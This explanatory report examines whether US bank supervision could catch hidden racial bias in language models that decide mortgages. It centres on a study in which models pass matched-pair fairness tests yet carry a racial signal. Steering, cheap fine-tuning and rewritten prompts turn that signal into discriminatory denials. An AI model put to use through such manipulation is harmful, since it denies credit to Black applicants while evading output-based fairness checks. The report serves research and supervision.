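# How bank supervisors would handle hidden bias in language models that decide on loans

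## How banks check lending models and how a language model makes a credit decision

In underwriting, a lender weighs the risk that an applicant will not repay, then approves, prices or denies the loan. Banks have used statistical models for this for decades, and US supervisors check both the models and the resulting decisions. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also process a loan application and recommend or make the decision. A model used this way is a language model underwriter.

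The checks on bank lending were developed for models simple enough to write out on a page and for decisions that an examiner could count. These checks are poorly suited to some language models, which approve Black and White applicants at equal rates but hold racial information internally. A small change to the model or its instructions can turn that information into unequal decisions, and the approval rates do not reveal this vulnerability. Whether the existing checks could deal with it depends on what each one examines and on how the model gets from an application to a decision.

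### The supervisors and their examiners

A US bank's main supervisor depends on its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks in the Federal Reserve System, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises insured state banks outside it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal consumer finance law and examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance. State agencies charter and examine state banks, and they license the non-bank companies that make many US mortgages.

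An examiner is an agency employee who inspects a bank from the inside by reading its policies and model documents, questioning staff and sampling loan files, then writes up what needs to change. In interviews for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, officials at the banking agencies said they examine AI when they identify it as relevant in their risk planning, usually as part of a wider review of the bank's soundness, information technology or legal compliance. The OCC had issued 17 "matters requiring attention", or formal findings that a bank must correct, about AI since fiscal year 2020.

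The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. According to GAO, many of the banks managed their AI models satisfactorily, and the review produced no matters requiring attention. But some banks had classed their AI models as low risk, which can mean lighter and less frequent checks, and all seven gave the OCC only limited information about how they tested for bias. Scrutiny has since widened, and by June 2026 OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters story cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). One of their concerns was whether an AI system could infer data beyond its authorised limits. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) listed questions that had more to do with security, covering Chinese-developed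 technology, agents in cyber defence, and control over autonomous systems.

### One mortgage application and four checks

For example, an applicant might earn $90,000 a year and want to borrow $300,000 against a house worth $375,000. The loan is 80 per cent of the house's value, a figure called the loan-to-value ratio. The bank feeds these figures and the applicant's credit score into a model.

By then the model should have gone through validation. People who did not build it, either in another department or at an outside firm, test it and review its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data are fit for its purpose. They may also run it on old loans with known outcomes and compare the predicted defaults with the real ones. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that validation should generally come before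 first use under the banking agencies' guidance of April 2026, which does not cover generative AI. The review is manageable for a conventional scorecard, which may have twenty variables, each with a weight that the validator can read and question. If a heavier debt burden raises an applicant's score, the validator can identify the faulty weight.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. The bank compares predicted with actual defaults, checks that new applicants still resemble the people in the data used to build the model, and investigates unusual changes in approval rates. The $300,000 application becomes one data point in these checks. Monitoring, validation and the rules on who is responsible for a model are together called model risk management.

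If the model denies the loan, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require the bank to send the applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the denial or explain how to obtain them. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four language models on mortgage applications, notes that citing only the lender's internal standards does not satisfy the rule. Mortgage lenders also report their reasons for denial to the government, using nine standard codes. Some are concrete (debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral), and the last is "other".

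The fair-lending examination may come a year or more later, and examiners consider a single application mainly as part of a pattern. They compare approval rates and prices across groups, then pull the files of applicants who had similar applications but got different results. They can start with raw gaps between groups, such as those in denial rates. In 2023, lenders denied 16.6 per cent of Black applicants and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic White applicants for conventional first-lien home purchase loans, according to federal data that Agarwal and colleagues report. This gap does not prove discrimination, because the groups differ in income and credit history. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite research that found disparities persist after accounting for credit score, income, debt, loan-to-value ratio and loan size.

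Examiners sort such cases using two legal concepts. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait such as race. For example, a loan officer might ask Black applicants for two extra years of tax returns but waive the request for White applicants with the same file. Disparate impact, or the effects test, concerns a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a bank might refuse all mortgages under $150,000. If Black buyers in its area mostly buy cheaper houses, the rule shuts out far more of them, and the bank would have to show a good business reason for it. A 2026 amendment to Regulation B changed the status of disparate impact in credit law.

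### From prompt to decision

A language model receives the same application as text, along with instructions, and all of this text together is called the prompt. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, used a simple prompt. They told the model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter, listed six facts (name, credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county) and required a single letter in reply, A to approve or B to deny.

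Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google language model with about 12 billion parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 3,840 numbers. Each of the model's 48 layers then recalculates every token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the word "income" also reflects earlier details of the application. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. The final token's hidden state draws on everything before it, including the name, the credit score and the county.

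From that last hidden state the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked all tokens except A and B, and counted the application as approved if A scored higher. The difference between the two scores measures how firmly the model leans one way:

margin = score for A − score for B

To use invented numbers, if A scores 14.2 and B scores 12.7, the margin is 1.5. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), converts this margin into a probability of approval of about 82 per cent. If the applicant's income had been lower, the margin might have been −0.5, which would give a probability of about 38 per cent and lead to a denial.

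No step in this chain corresponds to a rule such as "deny if the loan-to-value ratio exceeds 95 per cent". Any credit policy the model has is spread across billions of parameters, and a validator cannot read them the way they would read the weights of a scorecard. But the bank or its vendor can measure the model's hidden states if it has access to the parameters. Anyone can get that access for an open-weight model such as Gemma, because its developer publishes the parameters.

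A lender would probably want reasons as well as a decision. Agarwal and colleagues asked their four models for a decision and, after a denial, for which of the nine standard reason codes applied. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it scores the possible next tokens based on the text so far, including its own earlier words. It therefore generates the stated reasons by the same process as the decision, after it has already written "deny".

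### How training changes the decision

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At this stage it continues documents and has no particular tendency to carry out tasks. Instruction tuning is a later round of training that makes the model follow instructions and avoid harmful or biased replies. It uses examples of requests with good answers, and often human ratings of alternative answers. This training can greatly change lending decisions. When Tripathy and Buckmann gave their mortgage prompt to the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, it approved every applicant regardless of credit risk, probably because the letter A, which stood for approval, is more common than B in ordinary text. The tuned version approved more applicants as credit scores rose.

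Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own past loan files so that the answers follow its lending policy. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, which takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation takes less. Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation keeps a matrix W fixed and adds a correction, so the model uses W + ba in place of W, where b is a narrow column of numbers and a is a narrow row. Only b and a need training.

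One of the grids in each layer of Gemma-3-12B measures 3,840 by 2,048 and holds about 7.9 million parameters, but the smallest possible correction to it takes only 3,840 + 2,048 = 5,888 numbers. Tripathy and Buckmann trained that many numbers, in a single layer, to see how little it takes to alter a model's lending decisions. A bank can also change those decisions without any training, by rewriting the prompt.

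### How far lenders use language models

Adoption figures tend to blur three different jobs: reading documents, supplying features to a conventional scoring model, and deciding.

A model that reads documents extracts figures from pay slips, tax returns and bank statements for somebody else to judge, but its work can still affect the applicant. In a bias test for *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that process mortgage applications, seven models were asked to identify which deposits on a list could be of foreign origin. They flagged 15.7 per cent of transfers from English names and 74.0 per cent of those from non-English names. Such a flag could lead to extra questions for the applicant before anyone has considered the credit risk.

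In the second job, the model turns text into an input, or feature, for a conventional scorecard. It might process a shopkeeper's letter about uneven earnings and return a rating for income stability, which the scorecard weighs alongside the credit score. The language model itself approves or denies the loan, or recommends a decision, only in the third job.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that lenders were cautious about using AI to make credit decisions. Representatives of one large bank told GAO that banks avoid generative AI for underwriting mainly because of hallucinations, which are false but convincing outputs, though they said techniques to limit these were coming. That October, *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* (Ivey, 2025) described mortgage lenders for whom AI was normal but who hesitated to rely on it for originating loans. European banks seemed similarly cautious. The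 European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of them on credit scoring and fraud detection, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The ECB (2025) reported that AI credit-scoring models support human decisions, though banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans.

Broader surveys report higher figures, but these don't measure how many loans language models decide. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54 per cent of responding financial firms had AI for credit risk and underwriting at the pilot stage or beyond. That figure covers every kind of AI, including machine-learning scorecards that process no text, and most of these projects were still pilots or in development. Generative AI had reached 71 per cent of firms, but that figure includes every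 use, from writing code to answering customers. In McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, which looks at credit specifically, most institutions surveyed were testing generative AI somewhere in their credit business, and 52 per cent had made adopting it a priority.

Language models are not the standard stand-alone credit model. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they typically predict worse than established methods on tabular financial data, citing comparisons from 2024 and 2025. They see the appeal of language models in handling unstructured text, and therefore in hybrid systems, where a language model supplies features used in the final decision. Its bias could pass into the decision through those features, even at a lender that never lets a language model decide.

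Supervisors and mortgage buyers are already writing rules with such uses in mind. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners that lists credit decisioning first among banks' uses of "Super Intelligence", the agency's current term for AI. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders and so sets conditions for much of the market, has required its sellers and servicers to follow an AI governance framework since 6 August 2026. The requirements also cover third-party risks, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026). This matters because many lenders buy their AI from other companies. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures for 2024 in which 38 per cent of mortgage lenders used some form of AI, and 63 per cent of those relied on outside suppliers.

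## The experiment that found equal decisions and hidden racial differences

The evidence that a language model can make equal lending decisions while holding usable racial information comes mainly from a preliminary draft paper by Tripathy and Buckmann, dated May 2026. The Bank of England supported the research, and BlueDot Impact provided a computing grant for AI safety work. The paper does not represent Bank of England policy.

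The researchers began with a matched-pair test, which the model passed. They then measured the hidden states behind those equal decisions and interfered with the model in several ways to find out whether the racial information in them could change an outcome.

### Equal decisions on 1,500 pairs

The design follows a 2004 field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some under typically White names and some under typically Black ones. Tripathy and Buckmann did the same with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. In each pair, one applicant had a name from a list of 15 typically White names and the other had a name from a list of 15 typically Black names. The two applications were otherwise identical: they had the same credit score band (one of 20), loan-to-value band (one of 15), county (one of ten),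 income (between $40,000 and $150,000) and loan amount (between $200,000 and $1 million). Only the names could therefore explain a consistent difference in decisions within pairs.

Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27 per cent of the White-name applications and 27.13 per cent of the Black-name ones, which is 409 against 407. (Both rates are low, probably because the applicants are invented. Their credit scores start at 300, and some of them want very large loans on modest incomes.) The model gave the two applications in a pair different answers only 22 times. It approved just the White-name version in 12 of those pairs and just the Black-name version in 10. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

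| | Black-name version approved | Black-name version denied |
|---|---|---|
| **White-name version approved** | 397 | 12 |
| **White-name version denied** | 10 | 1,081 |

The usual way to check a table like this is McNemar's test, for which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the formulas. The test ignores the 1,478 pairs in which both versions got the same answer. If names make no difference, each of the other 22 pairs is as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-name version won approval, and c the number in which only the Black-name version did. Then:

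χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|12 − 10| − 1)² / 22 = 1/22 ≈ 0.045

The "− 1" corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A result above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A result of 0.045 gives a p-value of about 0.83, the figure Tripathy and Buckmann report. This means that 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 about 83 per cent of the time. Fagerland and colleagues consider this version of the test too cautious. Without the correction, the result is 4/22, or 0.18, and the p-value drops to about 0.67, still far from significant.

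This result doesn't rule out a gap, but any gap is likely to be small. The 95 per cent confidence interval from the same counts runs from about half a percentage point in favour of Black names to three-quarters of a point in favour of White names.

Equal approval rates could hide unequal confidence, since an applicant who barely passes and one who passes easily both count as approved. So Tripathy and Buckmann also compared the margin between the two scores within each credit score band, controlling for income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county. They found no meaningful racial difference in the margin either. When they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead of a yes or no, the ratings rose with credit scores, as the approvals had.

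The experiment found equal decisions when applicants' names signalled race. But Agarwal and colleagues signalled race through the applicant's neighbourhood, and three of their four models denied applications from minority areas significantly more often than financially identical ones from White areas, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

### Measuring the difference inside the model

A bank that ran only this test would conclude that Gemma ignores the applicant's name. To check whether it does so internally, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the hidden state of the prompt's final token at every layer. They then calculated a mean difference vector:

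μ = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ,B − hᵢ,W)

Here i stands for a pair, and hᵢ,B and hᵢ,W are the model's hidden states when it processes the Black-name and White-name versions of that pair. Each hidden state is a list of 3,840 numbers, so subtracting one from the other gives a list of 3,840 differences. Σ means adding these lists over all pairs, and N is the number of pairs, so μ is the average difference. Each layer has its own μ. Averaging tends to cancel out the peculiarities of individual names and leaves what the Black names share and the White names lack.

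The length of μ measures how far apart the two groups are. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a vector with entries 3 and 4 has length 5. In Gemma, the length starts near 0, climbs steadily to about 1,200 at the second-to-last layer, then falls to about 8 at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann take this to mean that the model amplifies a racial signal across its layers and suppresses it just before answering, with the final layer acting as a kind of fail-safe.

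The climb between layers 24 and 46 roughly matches the growth in the hidden states themselves. At both layers, the difference vector is only about 1 per cent of the size of a typical hidden state. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper on tools for inspecting Gemma models, mentions that the size of hidden states varies across layers by several orders of magnitude. The two hidden states in a pair also point in almost the same direction throughout, as expected for prompts that share nearly all their words.

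The drop at the end may also have an explanation unrelated to race. Models of this type rescale the hidden state after the last layer, before they compute scores for the possible answers. Rescaling could shrink a measurement taken after that step, and Tripathy and Buckmann do not specify whether they measured before or after the rescaling.

### Steering approvals into denials

None of this shows that the difference matters to a lending decision. A model might register that a name is typically Black in the way it registers that a county is in Ohio, and do nothing with it. Activation steering tests this by adding the difference vector to the hidden state while the model runs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) set out the version of the technique that Tripathy and Buckmann used:

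h′ = h + d × α × μ

Here h is the original hidden state at the chosen layer, and h′ is the altered one that the model carries forward. The direction d is +1 to push the hidden state towards the Black-name average, or −1 to push it towards the White-name average. The strength of the push is α, and μ is the mean difference vector from that layer. When α is 1, the formula shifts the hidden state by the average difference between the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann tried values of α up to 40 and every second layer from 0 to 46.

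They ran this on 100 randomly chosen pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White-name and 31 Black-name applications. They pushed the 32 White-name approvals towards the Black-name average. The push had little effect in the early and late layers. At layers 18 to 24, with the strength at 40, it turned almost all of the approvals into denials, even though the income, credit score and loan in the prompt had not changed.

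The effect ran mostly one way. Pushing denied Black-name applications towards the White-name average produced hardly any approvals, as did pushing denied White-name applications towards the Black-name average. The draft is less clear about approved Black-name applications pushed towards the White-name average, though it reports in general terms that the effect is much weaker when both the group and the direction are reversed. That case matters because, if any hard push turns approvals into denials, the vector's racial content explains very little.

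Tripathy and Buckmann see the asymmetry as a sign that instruction tuning taught the model a complicated association between race and creditworthiness and suppressed it unevenly. Some of the asymmetry may come from the applicants' starting margins. Denials are concentrated among applicants with low credit scores, whose margins are on average below zero, so a push may have to move those margins further to change the decision.

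If the difference vector is about 1 per cent of the size of the hidden state, adding it 40 times makes a change about 40 per cent of that size, far more than an ordinary change of name produces. The 32 reversals therefore show that the racial difference can cause a denial when amplified, but not that it does so in normal use, and the matched-pair results suggest that it doesn't. There are also broader doubts about what steering proves. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that a steering vector can follow an answer's letter instead of its meaning.

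### Later layers and same-race names

The difference vector was longest in the late layers, where steering had almost no effect. The late-layer difference was either computational noise or a real signal that the model had stopped using by then.

Tripathy and Buckmann separated these possibilities with what they call cross-layer steering. They took the difference vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24, where the model does respond to steering. If the late vectors were noise, the decisions should not have changed systematically, but the vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength of only 10. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 also flipped a larger share of decisions than layer 24's own vector did at the same strength.

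This is decent evidence that the late-layer difference still carries something relevant to the decision, but weaker evidence that the signal has become more potent. The late vectors are also much longer, so multiplying them by ten produces a bigger push than multiplying shorter vectors by ten. *Genesis Steering* (2026), which compares steering vectors on other tasks, points out that longer vectors look more efficient for reasons unrelated to their direction unless researchers first scale them to equal length.

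A second control tested whether any change of name would produce a vector that flips decisions, since any two names differ in spelling and in how the model splits them into tokens. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of typically White names, and again with pairs of typically Black names. These placebo vectors were much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the hidden states, and much less effective at turning approvals into denials.

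An arbitrary change of name is not enough to explain the full effect, and the contrast between the groups matters. But the placebo vectors' effect may again be weaker partly because they are shorter, since multiplying a shorter vector by the same strength gives a smaller push. A racially associated name may also suggest social class or age, which this control cannot fully separate from race. A lender might not be much reassured to learn that the model was responding to class or age instead.

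### The opposite pattern in Qwen, and no clear result in Llama

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the main tests on two other open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Both models treated the 1,500 pairs equally in approvals and margins. In both, the difference between Black-name and White-name hidden states grew across the layers. In Qwen, it then shrank at the last layer, as it had in Gemma, but by less.

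Steering also changed Qwen's decisions, but it worked best on Black-name applications, whereas in Gemma it worked best on White-name ones. The sensitive layers were in the middle of Gemma and towards the end of Qwen. Both models have a hidden racial difference that can affect decisions while the decisions as deployed stay equal, but the differences between them make it hard to describe the finding as one kind of prejudice that language models share. Finding the direction of the effect and where it occurs in a model would require testing each model separately.

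Steering produced no reliable reversals in Llama. The researchers had restricted each model to answering A or B, but they could still check how much probability it would have given those two letters if it could choose any token. At the layers where steering affected Llama, the total fell below one half. The steered model would more often than not have written something other than a decision, so any flips between A and B meant little. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that Llama's smaller size is the cause and warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness. It isn't evidence of vulnerability either, so the steering finding rests on the other two models.

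### Fine-tuning and changes to the prompt

Steering requires someone to alter a model's hidden states while it runs, which would not happen by accident in a loan department. Fine-tuning and prompt changes are routine, and Tripathy and Buckmann tried both on Gemma.

They fine-tuned the model with the low-rank correction described earlier, which had 5,888 trainable numbers in one layer, or less than 0.00005 per cent of the model's parameters. They trained it on 500 pairs of applications, penalising the model for approving Black-name applicants and for departing from its original approval probabilities for White-name applicants. They then tested the result on 500 other pairs with different names and financial details, and repeated the process three times from different random starting points. The tuned models were consistently biased against Black names, and the computing time cost less than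 a dollar.

The researchers deliberately trained the model to discriminate, so the result shows how little effort that takes, but not how often a bank would introduce bias by mistake. On accidental bias, they cite 2024 research in which fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose weakened its safety training. They did not run an equivalent test for racial bias, such as fine-tuning Gemma on a lender's past decisions and checking whether a racial gap appeared.

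Changing only the prompt also produced unequal decisions. Four independent runs each ended with one prompt, which Tripathy and Buckmann tested on 500 pairs of applications held out from the process that produced it. None of the four prompts openly called for racial discrimination, an instruction that Gemma refuses. The approval rates were:

| Run | White-name applications approved (per cent) | Black-name applications approved (per cent) | Gap (percentage points) |
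|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 1.8 |

In the second run, the model approved 122 of the 500 White-name applications and 14 of the 500 Black-name applications with the same finances. In the fourth run, the difference was only nine applications. The wording of the prompt evidently matters a great deal. These prompts were written to create a gap, so they are little evidence of how often a bank's own staff would write something similar while trying to tighten credit policy.

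The same model, with the same parameters, had a gap of 0.13 points under one set of instructions and nearly 28 points under another. This may be the most important part of the study for a supervisor, because it is worrying whether or not one accepts the claims about hidden states.

It is less certain that the hidden racial difference made this possible. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that it did, which is reasonable, since a model that retained no information about race could hardly discriminate by race when prompted. But the application includes the applicant's name, and a model may only need to recognise it. They did not measure whether models with a longer difference vector, or a stronger response to steering, are more susceptible to prompts or fine-tuning. They list that comparison as future work, and they ran both of these experiments only on Gemma. Until someone makes the comparison, a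 bank could not tell which of two candidate models was safer to deploy by measuring the vector in each.

### No single feature for race

If the racial information sat in one identifiable part of the model, a bank could monitor that part or switch it off. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for such a part with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that breaks a hidden state down into a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of surgery or a passage in French.

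The researchers used the autoencoders that McDougall and colleagues had released for Gemma, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they estimated how much its activity differed between Black-name and White-name applications after accounting for credit score, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount and county. They then examined the features with the largest differences and found none with a recognisable connection to race.

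Tripathy and Buckmann offer two explanations. The information may be spread thinly over many features, so that a search for single features would miss it, while steering can still pick it up because the difference vector uses the whole hidden state. Or the dictionaries, with about 16,000 entries each, may have been too small. The second explanation is easy to test because McDougall and colleagues also released dictionaries with up to a million entries for the same four layers.

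Dictionaries of that smaller size have revealed racial features elsewhere. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied them to two earlier Gemma models processing hospital discharge notes. In each model they found a single feature that tracked whether a patient was Black. It responded to "African American" and, in the smaller model, also to mentions of cocaine and incarceration. Turning the feature up raised the share of predictions that a patient would turn belligerent by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Turning up a corresponding feature for White patients made little difference.

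Hospital notes contain much more text than a six-line mortgage application, so there may have been more for a feature to respond to. Ahsan and Wallace also found that a feature's published label can mislead in a new setting. One feature labelled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements. Failing to find a race feature is therefore poor evidence that a model holds no racial information, and the steering results suggest that Gemma does hold some.

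### Limits of the study

Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They studied three open-weight models, and developers use different methods to make models follow instructions and avoid bias, which may affect the models' hidden states differently. They also cannot tell which part of Gemma's training produced equal decisions alongside unequal hidden states, or whether the difference existed before instruction tuning. The untuned version approves everybody, so its decisions are not a useful comparison.

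Newer models may behave differently. Google has since released Gemma 4, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. But those tests measure what a model writes, and Gemma 3 had already passed the output test that matters here.

The experiment used only invented mortgage applications. Each contained six facts and none of the pay slips, letters or explanations that would give a lender a reason to use a language model. Tripathy and Buckmann say that employment, insurance and criminal sentencing would each need their own tests. There is some sign of a similar split in research on occupational bias. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that demographic information could change a model's internal representation of a user's competence even when behavioural tests showed limited effects.

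Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require AI vendors to pass steering tests like theirs, but they leave open whether vendors should remove racial information from a model altogether. That information may have legitimate uses in other tasks, and removing it could make the model worse at them. Nobody has yet measured this effect in a model that decides on loans.

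## The view that existing supervision is enough

Several current and former bank supervisors think existing law and supervision can deal with AI in banking, a view that would extend to a language model that underwrites loans and has racial information in its hidden states. Martin Gruenberg, a former chair of the FDIC, urged Congress to consider first how any new AI law would affect the agencies' existing powers, according to American Banker's *Regulators say they have the tools to address AI risks*. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked in a Federal Reserve speech of November 2024 whether the existing frameworks were sufficient. By July 2026 she favoured a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). A model that denies mortgages would be hard to call low-risk, so it is unclear from her remark how closely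 she would want examiners to look at one.

### Why general principles might be enough

Much of good model supervision is the same for a model with 12 billion parameters as for a scorecard with twenty weights. In both cases, a bank needs to know what the model is for, test it before relying on it, have independent experts challenge it, watch its results and understand its limits. These are the main principles of the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued jointly.

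The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies or misuses it. This warning closely fits the Gemma experiment, in which the model made unequal decisions once researchers rewrote its prompt. A validator who took the warning seriously would want to check whether changing a model's prompt makes its decisions unequal, and would not need a special rule about language models to do so.

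Supporters of this view also want controls to increase with the harm a failure could cause. In its examiner framework, the OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same logic, a language model that denies mortgages deserves close attention because of what a denial does to the applicant, even if the bank has not yet established how the model works.

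A lender's legal duties, such as not discriminating by race, are also the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model makes the decision. Adrienne Harris, then New York's banking superintendent, told bankers they could not excuse a discriminatory algorithm by saying a vendor wrote it and they did not know how it worked, according to American Banker's *Don't blame vendors for AI bias, Adrienne Harris tells bankers*.

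Rules about a particular technology can also go out of date quickly. Stanley (2026) says in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that generative AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to face its risks. The steering results give this argument some support, because a rule that required steering would have been useless to a lender using Llama. A general duty to know a model's weaknesses would let each bank choose a test that works on its own model.

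A separate regime for AI would also take time to build. Meghji, who writes a newsletter for practitioners, thinks banks are wrong to treat AI as a new category with its own committee, policy and "eighteen months of consultants". Meghji advises banks to put high-risk AI through their existing programme of validation, monitoring and change control. Each bank should then record where that programme is hard to apply, for instance because a vendor keeps updating the model, and how it compensates.

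This view is weak because a general principle does not specify where to look for hidden bias. The duty to understand a model's limits covers an internal vulnerability once somebody has found it. But a validator could follow the principle in good faith, run 1,500 matched pairs, see equal approval rates and stop. There is some evidence that general principles leave such gaps. When the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks, the older and more detailed 2011 guidance was in force, and the agency still learned little about the banks' tests for bias.

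### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

The three agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if it does business outside ordinary community banking. The OCC and the Federal Reserve set no asset threshold in 2011, and the FDIC set one of $1 billion when it adopted the old guidance in 2017, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

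The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model. The 2011 definition covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn inputs into quantitative estimates. The method must now be "complex", and one based only on mathematical theories no longer qualifies. The new definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

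A language model that underwrites loans might fit even the narrower definition, since a probability of approval is a quantitative estimate. It would have fitted the 2011 definition more clearly, because Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the earlier text expressly covered methods with partly or wholly qualitative inputs, as long as the output was a number.

In a footnote to their guidance on model risk, the agencies call generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, "novel and rapidly evolving", and they exclude both from the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these systems are still subject to supervision, because the general expectations on banks apply to them. The guidance sets no enforceable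 standards, but in another footnote the agencies leave open the possibility of acting against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the case for relying on general principles, because if the principles don't depend on the technology, novelty is a poor reason to leave a technology out. Supporters can answer that the agencies excluded generative AI from only one document, and that a bank's duties still cover it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the fair reply that the OCC was right to remove a framework that suited language models badly, but took a risk by putting nothing in its place. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite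 direction from the banking agencies.

The boundary also produces an odd result for hybrid systems. The guidance covers a scorecard that uses a language model's rating of an applicant, and the agencies consider critically assessing a model's inputs to be part of testing it, so the validator has a reason to ask whether the rating is racially biased. If the bank drops the scorecard and lets the language model decide alone, the validator loses that reason, even though the language model now has more influence over the decision.

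The bulletin that accompanied the guidance in April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), mentions the agencies' plan to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so its exact questions remain unknown. The agencies issued an earlier request in March 2021, about financial institutions' use of AI and machine learning. In its reply, ABA, the American bankers' trade association, asked them to encourage voluntary pilot programmes.

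In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The claim that existing supervision is enough therefore has to hold without that guidance.

### The OCC examiner framework

In November the OCC addressed the technologies that the April guidance had excluded, but only in a document for its own examiners. There the OCC explains that the April principles apply to other kinds of AI, which makes the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

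The OCC instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It says AI can introduce, amplify or modify risks that a bank already manages, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. On this view, a racial gap in loan approvals caused by a language model would be a compliance problem. A bank may classify each use of AI by the consequences of failure, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, not by its technical sophistication.

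Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, goes through the components. Several bear on a language model underwriter:

- **Model risk.** Some principles of model risk management may be useful for validating and monitoring generative AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences of the use, the speed at which the system changes, and whether the same input can produce different answers.
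- **Testing.** The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is.
- **Monitoring.** A bank may track both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.
- **Compliance.** AI changes none of a bank's legal obligations, but its opacity and speed may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach.
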